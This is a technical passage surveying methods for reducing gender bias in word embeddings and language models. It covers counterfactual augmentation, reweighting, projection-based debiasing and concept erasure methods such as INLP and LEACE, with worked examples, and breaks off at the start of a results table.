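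CDS balances the counts only on average. If the 100 occurrences of "engineer" are in different documents, about 50 will end up near each pronoun, with a standard deviation of 5, whereas CDA would put exactly 100 near each. A word that occurs in only a few documents can therefore stay or become unbalanced by chance. But CDS keeps the corpus the same size, which matters because word2vec's training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. CDA would double the corpus again for each further attribute a developer wants to balance.

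The same researchers replaced the rule about named people with a Names Intervention, which swaps first names along with the other gendered words. "Tom" and "he" then change together, and the program doesn't need to work out who "he" is. The partners come from US Social Security records, which list how many boys and girls received each name. For the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender, the method plots a point whose coordinates are the number of people of the name's more common gender and the number of the other gender. It then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of male names $m_i$ with female names $f_j$ that has the smallest total distance:

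$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{2500} \lVert m_i - f_{\pi(i)} \rVert$$

Pairing the names is a bipartite matching problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. The distance between two names reflects both frequency and gender-specificity because either alone gives poor pairs. Matching on frequency alone could pair "John" with "Taylor", which both men and women use, so many swaps would fail to change the gender. Matching on specificity alone could pair the common "James" with the rare "Sybil", which would then appear almost entirely in contexts that came from men and become associated with them. Name-recognition software keeps the method from swapping ordinary words such as "rose" and "mark". In tests, adding name swaps made more difference than substituting the swapped text for the original instead of adding it as a copy.

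### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing one noun means changing the words that agree with it. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) has to become "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a procedure for this with four steps:

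1. Parse the sentence to find each word's base form, its grammatical tags and the word it depends on.
2. Change the gender tag of one noun that denotes a person.
3. Infer which other tags must change.
4. Generate the new form of each affected word.

The third step uses a probability model over all the tags $m$ in the sentence:

$$\Pr(m) \propto \prod_{(i,j)} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i, m_j)$$

The product runs over pairs of words that the parse links, such as an adjective and its noun. The factor $\psi$ is large when the two words' tags fit together. The factor $\phi_i$ is greater than 1 if word i keeps its original tag and equals 1 otherwise, which discourages needless changes. Once "ingeniera" is feminine, the most probable tags for the other words make "la", "alemana" and "experta" feminine and leave "es" unchanged.

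On sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, the method produced the right form for 90 per cent of words in Spanish and 87 per cent in Hebrew. Many words never need to change, so a better measure is the share of necessary tag changes it found, which was 74 per cent in Spanish and 62 per cent in Hebrew. It often fails when "and" joins two nouns. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may change the gender of "ingeniero" but not of "escritor", because it does not detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

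Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on the augmented text in four languages and compared the probabilities of phrases such as "El ingeniero bueno" and "La ingeniera buena" (the good engineer). Their measure of stereotyping fell by an average factor of 2.5, with the smallest reduction in Italian (1.2) and the largest in Spanish (5.0). Swapping nouns without fixing gender agreement led the Spanish model to give the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" the highest probability of four versions of the phrase.

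### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting leaves the text as it is and changes how much each example counts in training. It needs a label for the group g and for the attribute y of every example. Kamiran and Calders give each example the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Each example's weight is the share of examples that would combine g and y if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. In an invented collection of 100 biographies, 50 are of men and 50 of women, and 40 are of engineers, 8 of them women. If gender and job were independent, female engineers would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of the collection. They actually make up 8 per cent, so each female engineer's biography gets a weight of 20/8 = 2.5.

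| Biographies | Number | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 32 | 0.625 | 20 |
| Female engineers | 8 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Men in other jobs | 18 | 1.67 | 30 |
| Women in other jobs | 42 | 0.71 | 30 |

After weighting, 40 per cent of each gender are engineers. During training, the program multiplies each example's error by that example's weight. The eight female engineers each have a weight of 2.5 and together carry a fifth of the total, so anything peculiar to those women also counts two and a half times as much.

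Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling for learning algorithms that cannot use weights. Uniform sampling draws biographies at random, with replacement, until each group reaches its weighted count. Here it would draw 20 times each from the eight female engineers and the 32 male ones, so it would repeat some of the women's biographies and leave out at least 12 of the men's. On average this has the same effect as weighting, but it adds noise and discards text. Preferential sampling first trains a model to rank the examples, then duplicates or removes those closest to the boundary between the classes, where discrimination is most likely to have affected the outcome. In Kamiran and Calders' experiments, it was among the methods that reduced discrimination most with the least loss of accuracy.

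The weights also change a classifier's predictions, and not always for the better. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show that in a logistic regression that includes the group as an input, they shift the predicted log-odds for group g by

$$\text{logit}\,P(y) - \text{logit}\,P(y \mid g)$$

In the biographies, this reweighting lowers a man's log-odds of being an engineer by 0.98 and raises a woman's by 1.25. The shift is a correction if the collection underrepresents female engineers, but it causes errors if the collection is accurate. Ionescu and colleagues simulated an accurate collection in which 13.5 per cent of a minority group had a condition, against 10 per cent of the majority. With reweighting, the classifier missed 36.8 per cent of the minority's cases, up from 30.7 per cent. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so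 checking it alone would not have revealed the harm.

The weights also do not guarantee equal error rates unless the two outcomes are equally common, according to *FairBalance* (2021). *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared weighting schemes on several datasets using two measures of fairness. On both measures, weights from a fixed formula showed no statistically significant improvement over equal weights.

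### Whether weights still matter after long training

When a large neural network fits its training data perfectly, weights on the examples may stop having an effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded with each further pass through the data if the network could classify every training example correctly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes the same pattern in networks that sorted photographs of cats and dogs. The share of images that a network labelled as dogs followed the weights at first, but after many passes, networks trained with different weights made similar predictions.

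Weights lose influence once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. Further training then tends to move the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and a weight increases the penalty for an error on an example but does not move the example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Byrd and Lipton found that two common training techniques, L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, partly restored the influence of the weights, but a developer would then have to tune an unrelated setting to get the intended balance. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists alternatives designed for networks that can classify every training example correctly, including importance tempering.

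These experiments concern classifiers, and the result probably does not carry over to learning embeddings from a large corpus. If "the engineer said that" is sometimes followed by "he" and sometimes by "she", no model can predict both with certainty, so the weights continue to determine the probabilities it learns. The fading is a more serious concern when a developer trains a large model for many passes on a small labelled collection, such as the 100 biographies. The effect of duplicating examples should fade in the same way, since each copy is identical to the original.

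### Counterfactuals written by a language model

A dictionary swap can produce text that nobody would write. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives the example of a biography where Amy "received her Bachelor of Science", which the dictionary changes to Frank receiving "his Spinster of Science". The paper's own neural generator kept the "Bachelor of Science" but changed a later "Bachelor of Nursing" to a "Master", which altered a fact about the person.

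*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) combines the dictionary with a large language model to debias a smaller one. Its method, Context-CDA, first swaps the gendered words in a collection of news commentary. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct then rewrites each swapped sentence with more context. Next, the method estimates how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each rewrite and discards the most uncertain 30 per cent. Finally, the smaller model trains further on the remaining rewrites. The table shows the results on the gender items of the two benchmarks, where 50 is neutral for both bias scores.

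| Model | StereoSet stereotype score | Language-modelling score | Combined score (icat) | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

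Plain CDA damaged BERT's language modelling so much that its combined score fell below the untreated model's. Context-CDA avoided most of this damage, although both models still lost a point or two. Context-CDA's advantage in reducing bias is smaller, and on CrowS-Pairs plain CDA brought GPT-2 slightly closer to 50. Parihar and colleagues chose the 30 per cent threshold by comparing results on these same benchmarks, so the scores are somewhat too favourable. The filter removes rewrites that confuse the smaller model, but it does not check for stereotypes, so any that Llama adds can pass through.

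### Limits built into the methods

A badly chosen pair in the word list can leave a word as unbalanced as it was before. Lu and colleagues pair "manager" with "manageress" in their list, and *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) still uses the pair. Suppose a corpus has 80 sentences of the form "he is the manager" and 20 of the form "she is the manager". The swapped copies read "she is the manageress" and "he is the manageress", so "manager" still appears with "he" 80 times and with "she" 20 times. Leaving "manager" off the list would have produced 100 of each. Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticise the pair for preserving a male reading of a word that has become neutral. They also point to variant spellings, such as "mum" and "mom", and to words with no partner, such as "breastfeed". Stańczak and Augenstein add that good lists of pairs can be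 expensive to collect.

Webster and colleagues found that some of the benefit of swapping spread to words outside the swap list, but most did not. They had BERT complete sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college" and counted the completions that depended significantly on gender. Pretraining with swapped nouns and pronouns reduced the average count per sentence pattern from 1.0 to 0.1 for sentences with gendered nouns such as "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for sentences with first names. In another test, they replaced only names beginning with A to M, choosing the gender of each new name at random. The count fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z.

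Swapping words in pairs also assumes two genders, so it leaves a sentence about someone who goes by "they" unchanged. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that research on debiasing has almost entirely ignored non-binary people. Words for other groups are even less interchangeable than words for men and women. Exchanging "Muslim" and "Christian" in a sentence about Ramadan makes it false, and a correct version would also have to change the festival, the place of worship and the clergy. The Names Intervention might extend to race, since some names signal it, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues expected suitable pairs to be hard to find.

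Even with a perfect list of word pairs to swap, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) leaves correlations among neutral words in place. It balances the "his" and "her" columns of the co-occurrence table but only doubles the counts of "nurse" near "receptionist" or "caring", so indirect bias can remain. Reweighting does affect these counts, because it changes the influence of whole documents, but it makes only the labelled group and attribute independent of each other. Words that reveal a person's gender in other ways can remain associated with the job.

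All of these methods also require training. Webster and colleagues needed 36 hours on an 8-by-16 array of TPUs, Google's AI chips, to pretrain the larger version of BERT with two-sided CDA, and that model has only 334 million parameters. Training an already pretrained model further on swapped text takes much less computation.

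## What mathematics proves about projection and erasure

The strongest theoretical argument for correcting vectors after training is a theorem about static embeddings. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved that, under certain conditions, projecting gender out of word vectors is equivalent to training on a perfectly unbiased corpus. Later concept erasure methods instead offer guarantees about what a probe can extract from the vectors. In practice, debiasing often fails to meet the conditions that both kinds of proof require.

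### When projection equals training on an unbiased corpus

The theorem covers embeddings trained to factorise a word-context matrix M into word vectors W and context vectors C such that $WC^{\top} = M$. In GloVe, M holds the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. In the skip-gram version of word2vec, the factorisation is implicit and M holds pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance.

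Let S be a set of word pairs, such as "he" and "she". A word w is unbiased with respect to S if

$$M_{w,x} = M_{w,y} \quad \text{for every pair } (x,y) \in S$$

and the corpus is unbiased if this is true of every word outside S. In the invented counts of the first section, "engineer" is biased because it occurs 80 times near "his" and 20 times near "her".

Now take the difference $x - y$ for each pair, and let B be the span of these differences, meaning every direction that combinations of them can produce. Subtract from each word outside S its projection onto B, which gives a corrected vector $w_d$. According to the theorem, the matrix that the corrected vectors reproduce is unbiased with respect to S. The proof has three steps:

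1. If the model reproduces M without error, then $M_{w,x} - M_{w,y} = w \cdot (x_c - y_c)$, where $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the context vectors of x and y.
2. If the pairs also share the same difference vector, every context vector is a fixed multiple λ of the word vector. The right-hand side is then $\lambda\, w \cdot (x - y)$.
3. The corrected vector $w_d$ is at right angles to $x - y$, so putting it in place of w makes the difference zero.

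The theorem's unbiased corpus differs from the one that counterfactual data augmentation would produce by swapping words. If the vectors for "his" and "her" are equally long, the corrected entry for "engineer" is halfway between log 80 and log 20 in both columns, or 40 occurrences near each word. Augmentation would give 100 near each. The theorem also yields only a matrix of numbers, and there may be no real text with those counts.

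Hard debiasing, as people normally use it, does not meet the proof's conditions. Trained vectors only approximate the table of counts. The method removes only the first principal component of ten differences, whereas the proof requires removing their whole span. It also scales all vectors to length 1, which Ethayarajh and colleagues advise against because normalised vectors may no longer reproduce M.

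### What the theorem leaves out

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the pairs in S. If S contains "man" and "woman" but not "policeman" and "policewoman", and the difference vectors of the two pairs point in different directions, a corrected word can still be closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues warned that an incomplete set of pairs leaves traces of gender, and suggested this as a reason debiased words still cluster by gender.

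In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) measured how much gender information can remain after removing an incomplete set of directions. They removed all ten differences between the usual gendered word pairs from GloVe vectors, as the theorem prescribes. A linear classifier could still tell words that had leaned male from words that had leaned female with 80.7 per cent accuracy, down from 100 per cent before the removal.

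The theorem does not cover indirect bias, because the definition of an unbiased corpus puts no condition on the entry for two neutral words. Projecting out a single gender direction g of length 1 lowers the entry for "nurse" and "receptionist" by λ times the product of their components along g, but leaves anything else a shared stereotype contributes to that entry. The definition also does not distinguish stereotypes from meanings, so "queen" counts as biased unless someone exempts it. The theorem does not apply to contextual models such as BERT, which have no single matrix of this kind to factorise.

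### The flaw in WEAT, and an alternative

The same algebra explains why WEAT can show a bias where the corpus has none. An unbiased word w has equal dot products with x and y, but WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot products by the lengths of x and y, and those lengths depend on how frequent the words are. An unbiased word therefore scores zero only if x and y are equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that "man" and "woman" are roughly equally common in most corpora, so the objection is more serious for sets such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

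WEAT's effect size is also uninformative for very small word sets. With one target word on each side, the standard deviation in the denominator is half the size of the difference in the numerator, so the result is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. "Door" came out more male than "curtain" with the attribute words "masculine" and "feminine", but more female with "woman" and "man". Published tests use longer lists, which weakens this objection.

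Their replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA), is the dot product of a word vector with a gender direction b of length 1, without dividing by the word's length. For skip-gram vectors, a single pair (x, y) and no reconstruction error, it has a direct interpretation:

$$\beta(w; b) = w \cdot b = K_{xy} \log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid y)}$$

The logarithm compares how likely w is to occur near x and near y, and $K_{xy}$ depends only on the pair and the model. Researchers can therefore calculate the gender association that a word would have if the vectors reproduced the corpus exactly, and compare it with the word's actual association. The table shows the average size of both for vectors trained on Wikipedia.

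| Type of word | Number of words | Association in the corpus | Association in the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition ("queen") | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped ("nurse") | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral ("speed") | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training amplified the association for stereotyped words but left it unchanged on average for neutral words. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to indirect similarity: "nurse" moves towards women's words partly because it shares many contexts with them. The absolute figures depend on two estimated constants, but an error in these would affect all three rows, so the contrast between them is more reliable. This contrast is also a problem for the theorem's main condition, because the reconstruction error is systematic for the words that debiasing is meant to correct.

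RIPA also helps to choose which words to correct. The rule corrects a word only if its association with a direction from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife", exceeds its association with a direction from definitional pairs. Among strongly gendered analogies, this preserved 94.9 per cent of the appropriate ones and 36.7 per cent of the biased ones. The word list from Bolukbasi and colleagues omitted "godfather" and included "wolf cub". With that list, the same projection preserved 16.5 per cent of the appropriate analogies and 80.0 per cent of the biased ones, so the choice of words can evidently matter as much as the projection.

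### Learning the directions from labelled examples

Concept erasure replaces the short list of pairs with a large set of labelled vectors, and tries to stop any linear probe from predicting the label. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a vector θ.
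2. Subtract from every vector its component along θ, which makes this classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the results, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

"Null It Out" tested INLP on the 7,500 most male and 7,500 most female words in a GloVe vocabulary of 150,000, as measured by their position between "he" and "she", together with 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent. Removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent for the ten hand-picked ones. The vectors also agreed better with human similarity ratings (the correlation on one benchmark rose from 0.373 to 0.489).

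Other traces of gender remained. A small neural network recovered gender from the same vectors with 85.0 per cent accuracy. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, also nonlinear, did no better than chance, so the result depends heavily on the classifier used. The correlation between an occupation's original gender association and that of its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

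INLP also tends to remove more than it needs to. Suppose that each vector has two entries with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that only the first entry covaries with gender. The best linear regression for predicting gender weights the entries in the ratio 1 to −0.5, because the second entry helps cancel the part of the first that is unrelated to gender. Removing that direction leaves a mixture of both entries, which still covaries with gender. A second round removes the mixture too and leaves nothing, although deleting only the first entry would have removed all the covariance with gender.

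Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, avoid this waste by searching for the projection and the classifier together. The classifier's weights θ try to minimise the prediction error, while the projection P, which may remove only k dimensions, tries to maximise it:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P} \sum_{n} \ell\left(y_n,\, \theta^{\top} P x_n\right)$$

For linear regression, the solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between the vectors and gender. In the example, that direction is the first entry. Classification has no such formula. The set of projection matrices is also awkward to search, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE, the method for classification, therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages, and alternates between improving the classifier and improving the projection.

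When a property has two values, the direction to remove can be calculated without a search. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed a single direction, the difference between the average male and average female vectors. Removing it protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbours of random words less, although INLP had better WEAT scores.

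### The exact condition for linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why removing one direction can be enough. Let X be the vectors and Z the property, coded 0 or 1. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss function, no predictor of the form $b + w \cdot x$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The paper proves that X linearly guards Z if and only if the groups with Z = 0 and Z = 1 have the same mean vector, or equivalently, if Z has zero covariance with every entry of X.

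Equal means are sufficient because of Jensen's inequality, which implies that for a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's mean. If the means are equal, that prediction is the same number for both groups, so always guessing that number would do at least as well as the linear predictor.

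Equal means are also necessary. Start from the best constant guess under logistic loss, which is the overall share p of examples with Z = 1. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights w is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p - Z)\,X\right] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z)$$

Unless the covariance is zero, a small step of w in its direction lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

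Many transformations make the covariance zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\; \delta$$

where μ is the mean of the vectors, Σ their covariance matrix and δ their covariance with Z. The formula moves each vector along δ by an amount that depends on the best linear prediction of Z. In the two-entry example, an ordinary projection replaces the first entry with 0, and LEACE replaces it with half the second entry, which is its best estimate from information unrelated to gender. The mean squared change is 0.75 instead of 1.

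For a property with k values, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. It removed 17 dimensions to erase the 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT's vectors, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. Later layers of a deep network can recompute a property from what remains, so Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to each layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing.

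The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the formula. It also applies to expected loss and guarantees nothing about accuracy. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, with all men's vectors at 0 and women's split equally between −1 and 1. The means are equal, so a logistic probe does no better than chance, but a boundary at 0.5 classifies three quarters of people correctly.

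### When the property is correlated with the task

Erasing gender hurts performance on a task only slightly when gender has little to do with the task, and much more when the two are strongly correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the same effect with dialect, using tweets labeled for sentiment and for whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. They varied the share of African American English among the positive tweets, with the opposite share among the negative ones, and applied INLP to a sentiment classifier. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of tweets with a given true sentiment that the classifier labels correctly.

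| Share of African American English in positive tweets | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before INLP (%) | 76 | 78 | 81 | 84 |
| Accuracy after INLP (%) | 75 | 74 | 66 | 67 |
| Gap before INLP (percentage points) | 19 | 29 | 38 | 45 |
| Gap after INLP (percentage points) | 16 | 22 | 24 | 15 |

As the correlation grows, the covariance of the vectors with the group and their covariance with the task point in increasingly similar directions, so removing one removes much of the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement to LEACE. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for the smallest change P such that

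$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

where $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance of the vectors with the unwanted property and $\Sigma_{xy}$ their covariance with the task. This is possible only if the two covariances are not parallel.

In the two-entry example, suppose the covariance with the task is (0.6, 0.3). LEACE turns a vector $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0.5x_2, x_2)$, which halves the length of the task covariance. SPLINCE turns the vector into $(2x_2, x_2)$, which preserves the task covariance exactly but raises the mean squared change from 0.75 to 3. Both results depend on $x_2$ alone, so they contain the same information. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that LEACE and SPLINCE lead to identical predictions if a developer retrains a linear classifier on the corrected vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

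SPLINCE can therefore help only when the classifier stays fixed or its training includes regularisation. A fixed final layer is normal in language models, and Holstege and colleagues tested three Llama models on sentences such as "the plumber wanted that", measuring the odds that the next word is "he" rather than "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied these odds by 3.59 before correction, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, where 1 means no effect. For a score of factual gender, which separates "waiter" from "waitress", the factors were 15.71, 12.14 and 24.27. The factual-gender factors in Llama 3 8B were 19.02, 7.68 and 13.43. SPLINCE kept more of the factual information than LEACE in each model, but the factual effect ended up larger than the original in Llama 2 7B and smaller in Llama 3 8B. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in a model's middle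 layers.

### Traces that a linear probe cannot find

Equal means leave room for nonlinear patterns. Consider four equally common vectors:

| Vector | Gender | Product of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | female | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | female | 1 |
| (1, −1) | male | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | male | −1 |

Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the vectors linearly guard gender. A logistic probe trained on them gives every vector a probability of one half, but a small neural network can learn the product of the entries and identify gender every time. LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged. Real embeddings contain nonlinear traces of gender too, as shown by the 85 per cent accuracy that a neural network achieved after INLP.

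How much this matters depends partly on how models encode identity. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) trained a linear layer and a small neural network to recognise identity groups in the embeddings of models from 11 families, including BERT, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models. Across eight datasets, the linear layer did slightly better overall, by 0.079 standard deviations. The neural network did better by 0.55 on tweets in African American English and by 0.47 on Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments. Its advantage on Jigsaw carried over to other datasets, which suggests that it had learned something real about the groups.

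These results support starting with linear methods, but they are weak evidence that linear erasure is sufficient. The test used unmodified embeddings, where a linear probe can rely on the most obvious signal. After an eraser removes that signal, a nonlinear trace that added nothing before may still reveal the group.

Saillenfest and Lemberger target such traces directly. Their method, LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for a projection after which the whole distribution of vectors is the same for each group, not only the mean. It measures the remaining difference by comparing how similar vectors are within and between groups:

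$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here x and x' are vectors from one group, y and y' are from the other, and k is a Gaussian measure of similarity. The result is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The better version of the method applies LEACE first.

On BERT vectors for 399,423 biographies, a neural network recognised gender with 99.4 per cent accuracy before LEOPARD was applied. After LEOPARD cut the vectors from 768 dimensions to 150, accuracy was 55.9 per cent, close to the 53.5 per cent that guessing would achieve. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent. Two earlier nonlinear methods did worse on occupation, at 55.6 and 51.4 per cent. But on the tweets, the same two methods hid the writer's group better than LEOPARD and kept more of the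 sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's weaker results on the tweets to its linear projection, which has to delete many dimensions to remove a nonlinear pattern.

The 14.5-point drop in occupation accuracy is much larger than the drop with LEACE, which reduced accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent on similar BERT vectors. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trace this loss of accuracy step by step during erasure and find that it is smaller for more capable models, whose vectors keep different properties better separated.

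None of these experiments proves that gender is gone, because a stronger probe might still find it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give two conditions that would guarantee its removal. They train one network to compress each vector into a code, and another to rebuild the vector from the code and the gender label. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is statistically independent of gender, no probe can recover gender from the code, and the code retains everything else. The proof assumes that everything else about the person is independent of gender, which is rarely true of occupations. Training is also not guaranteed to meet either condition.

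Complete erasure may not be possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines it as zero mutual information between the vectors and the property, shows that some data do not allow it, and derives an upper bound on how much other information can remain when it is possible. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in *LEACE* that efficiently protecting against all nonlinear probes without destroying useful information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could encode gender like an encrypted message.

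### Leakage within groups

A classifier can fail to predict a property across a whole dataset and still predict it among people who share an occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this in 2020 and modified INLP to train each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem is unavoidable whenever the property and the task are correlated.

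The 100 invented biographies of the previous section show why. Of the 50 men, 32 are engineers, compared with 8 of the 50 women. Suppose a linear score for "engineer" is one point higher for engineers than for other people of the same gender. The difference in jobs alone would then make men average 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 points more than women. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so women must score 0.48 points higher than men in the same job. Anyone who knows a person's job can then use the score to guess their gender.

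More generally, the covariance between the vectors and the property is the average covariance within the task groups plus a part that arises because the groups differ both in their mean vectors and in how common the property is. An eraser that makes the total zero while keeping the groups' means apart must leave some covariance within at least one group. This applies to SPLINCE, which is designed to preserve the task signal. Perfect nonlinear erasure has a similar limit. If the vectors are independent of gender but still carry information about the job, someone who knows the job can learn something about gender from them.

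He and colleagues measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. The two are strongly correlated, since 88 per cent of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. The scores in the table are the probability that a randomly chosen positive image ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

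| Measure | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube, given the diagnosis (best attacker) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting the tube, given the diagnosis (linear attacker) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung (linear probe) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung (neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE vectors would have looked safe under two common checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theory guarantees. An attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. The second row is the better measure of the conflict in the proof, because much of the remaining leakage in the first row comes from nonlinear patterns, which LEACE is not designed to remove.

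TC-LEACE, the proposed alternative to LEACE, removes the covariance between the vectors and the tube label within each diagnosis group, but leaves in the vectors whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube. It hid the tube about as well as LEACE and lost far less of the linear task signal. But only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung, so the estimate for that group is imprecise.

On celebrity photographs, with 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones, LEACE left 91.5 to 97.3 per cent of the leakage within task groups, depending on the model. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly correlated. TC-LEACE reduced the harm to the task mainly in the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, and its advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

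## What can still be recovered from debiased vectors

After hard debiasing, every neutral word is exactly as close to "he" as to "she", but a simple program can usually still identify which of these words were closer to "she" before the correction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this in *Lipstick on a Pig*, using a set of tests that later researchers have often reused, and concluded that debiasing mostly hides gender bias. The tests establish that information about gender survives, but it is harder to settle whether that information is a bias, because words can stay close together through a shared stereotype or a shared topic.

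### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

Gonen and Goldberg examined two embeddings that other researchers had released. The first was the Google News word2vec embedding after hard debiasing, which they compared with the uncorrected version. The second was GN-GloVe, which is trained to concentrate gender in one reserved entry of each vector. They compared it with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same corpus. For each embedding, they started with the 50,000 most frequent words and removed words that the debiasing method treats as gendered, such as "mother", very long words, and words containing capitals, digits or punctuation. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

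A word's original bias is its projection onto the he-minus-she direction in the uncorrected embedding. In the clustering test, the k-means algorithm divided the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups of nearby vectors, without gender labels. The score is the percentage of words whose group matches their original bias, so 50 would mean the groups were unrelated to gender. In the classification test, a nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel) learned from 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and predicted the original bias of the other 4,000.

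Gonen and Goldberg also introduced a measure called bias by neighbours, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. They measured its correlation with the word's original bias, across the vocabulary and for a list of professions.

| Test | word2vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
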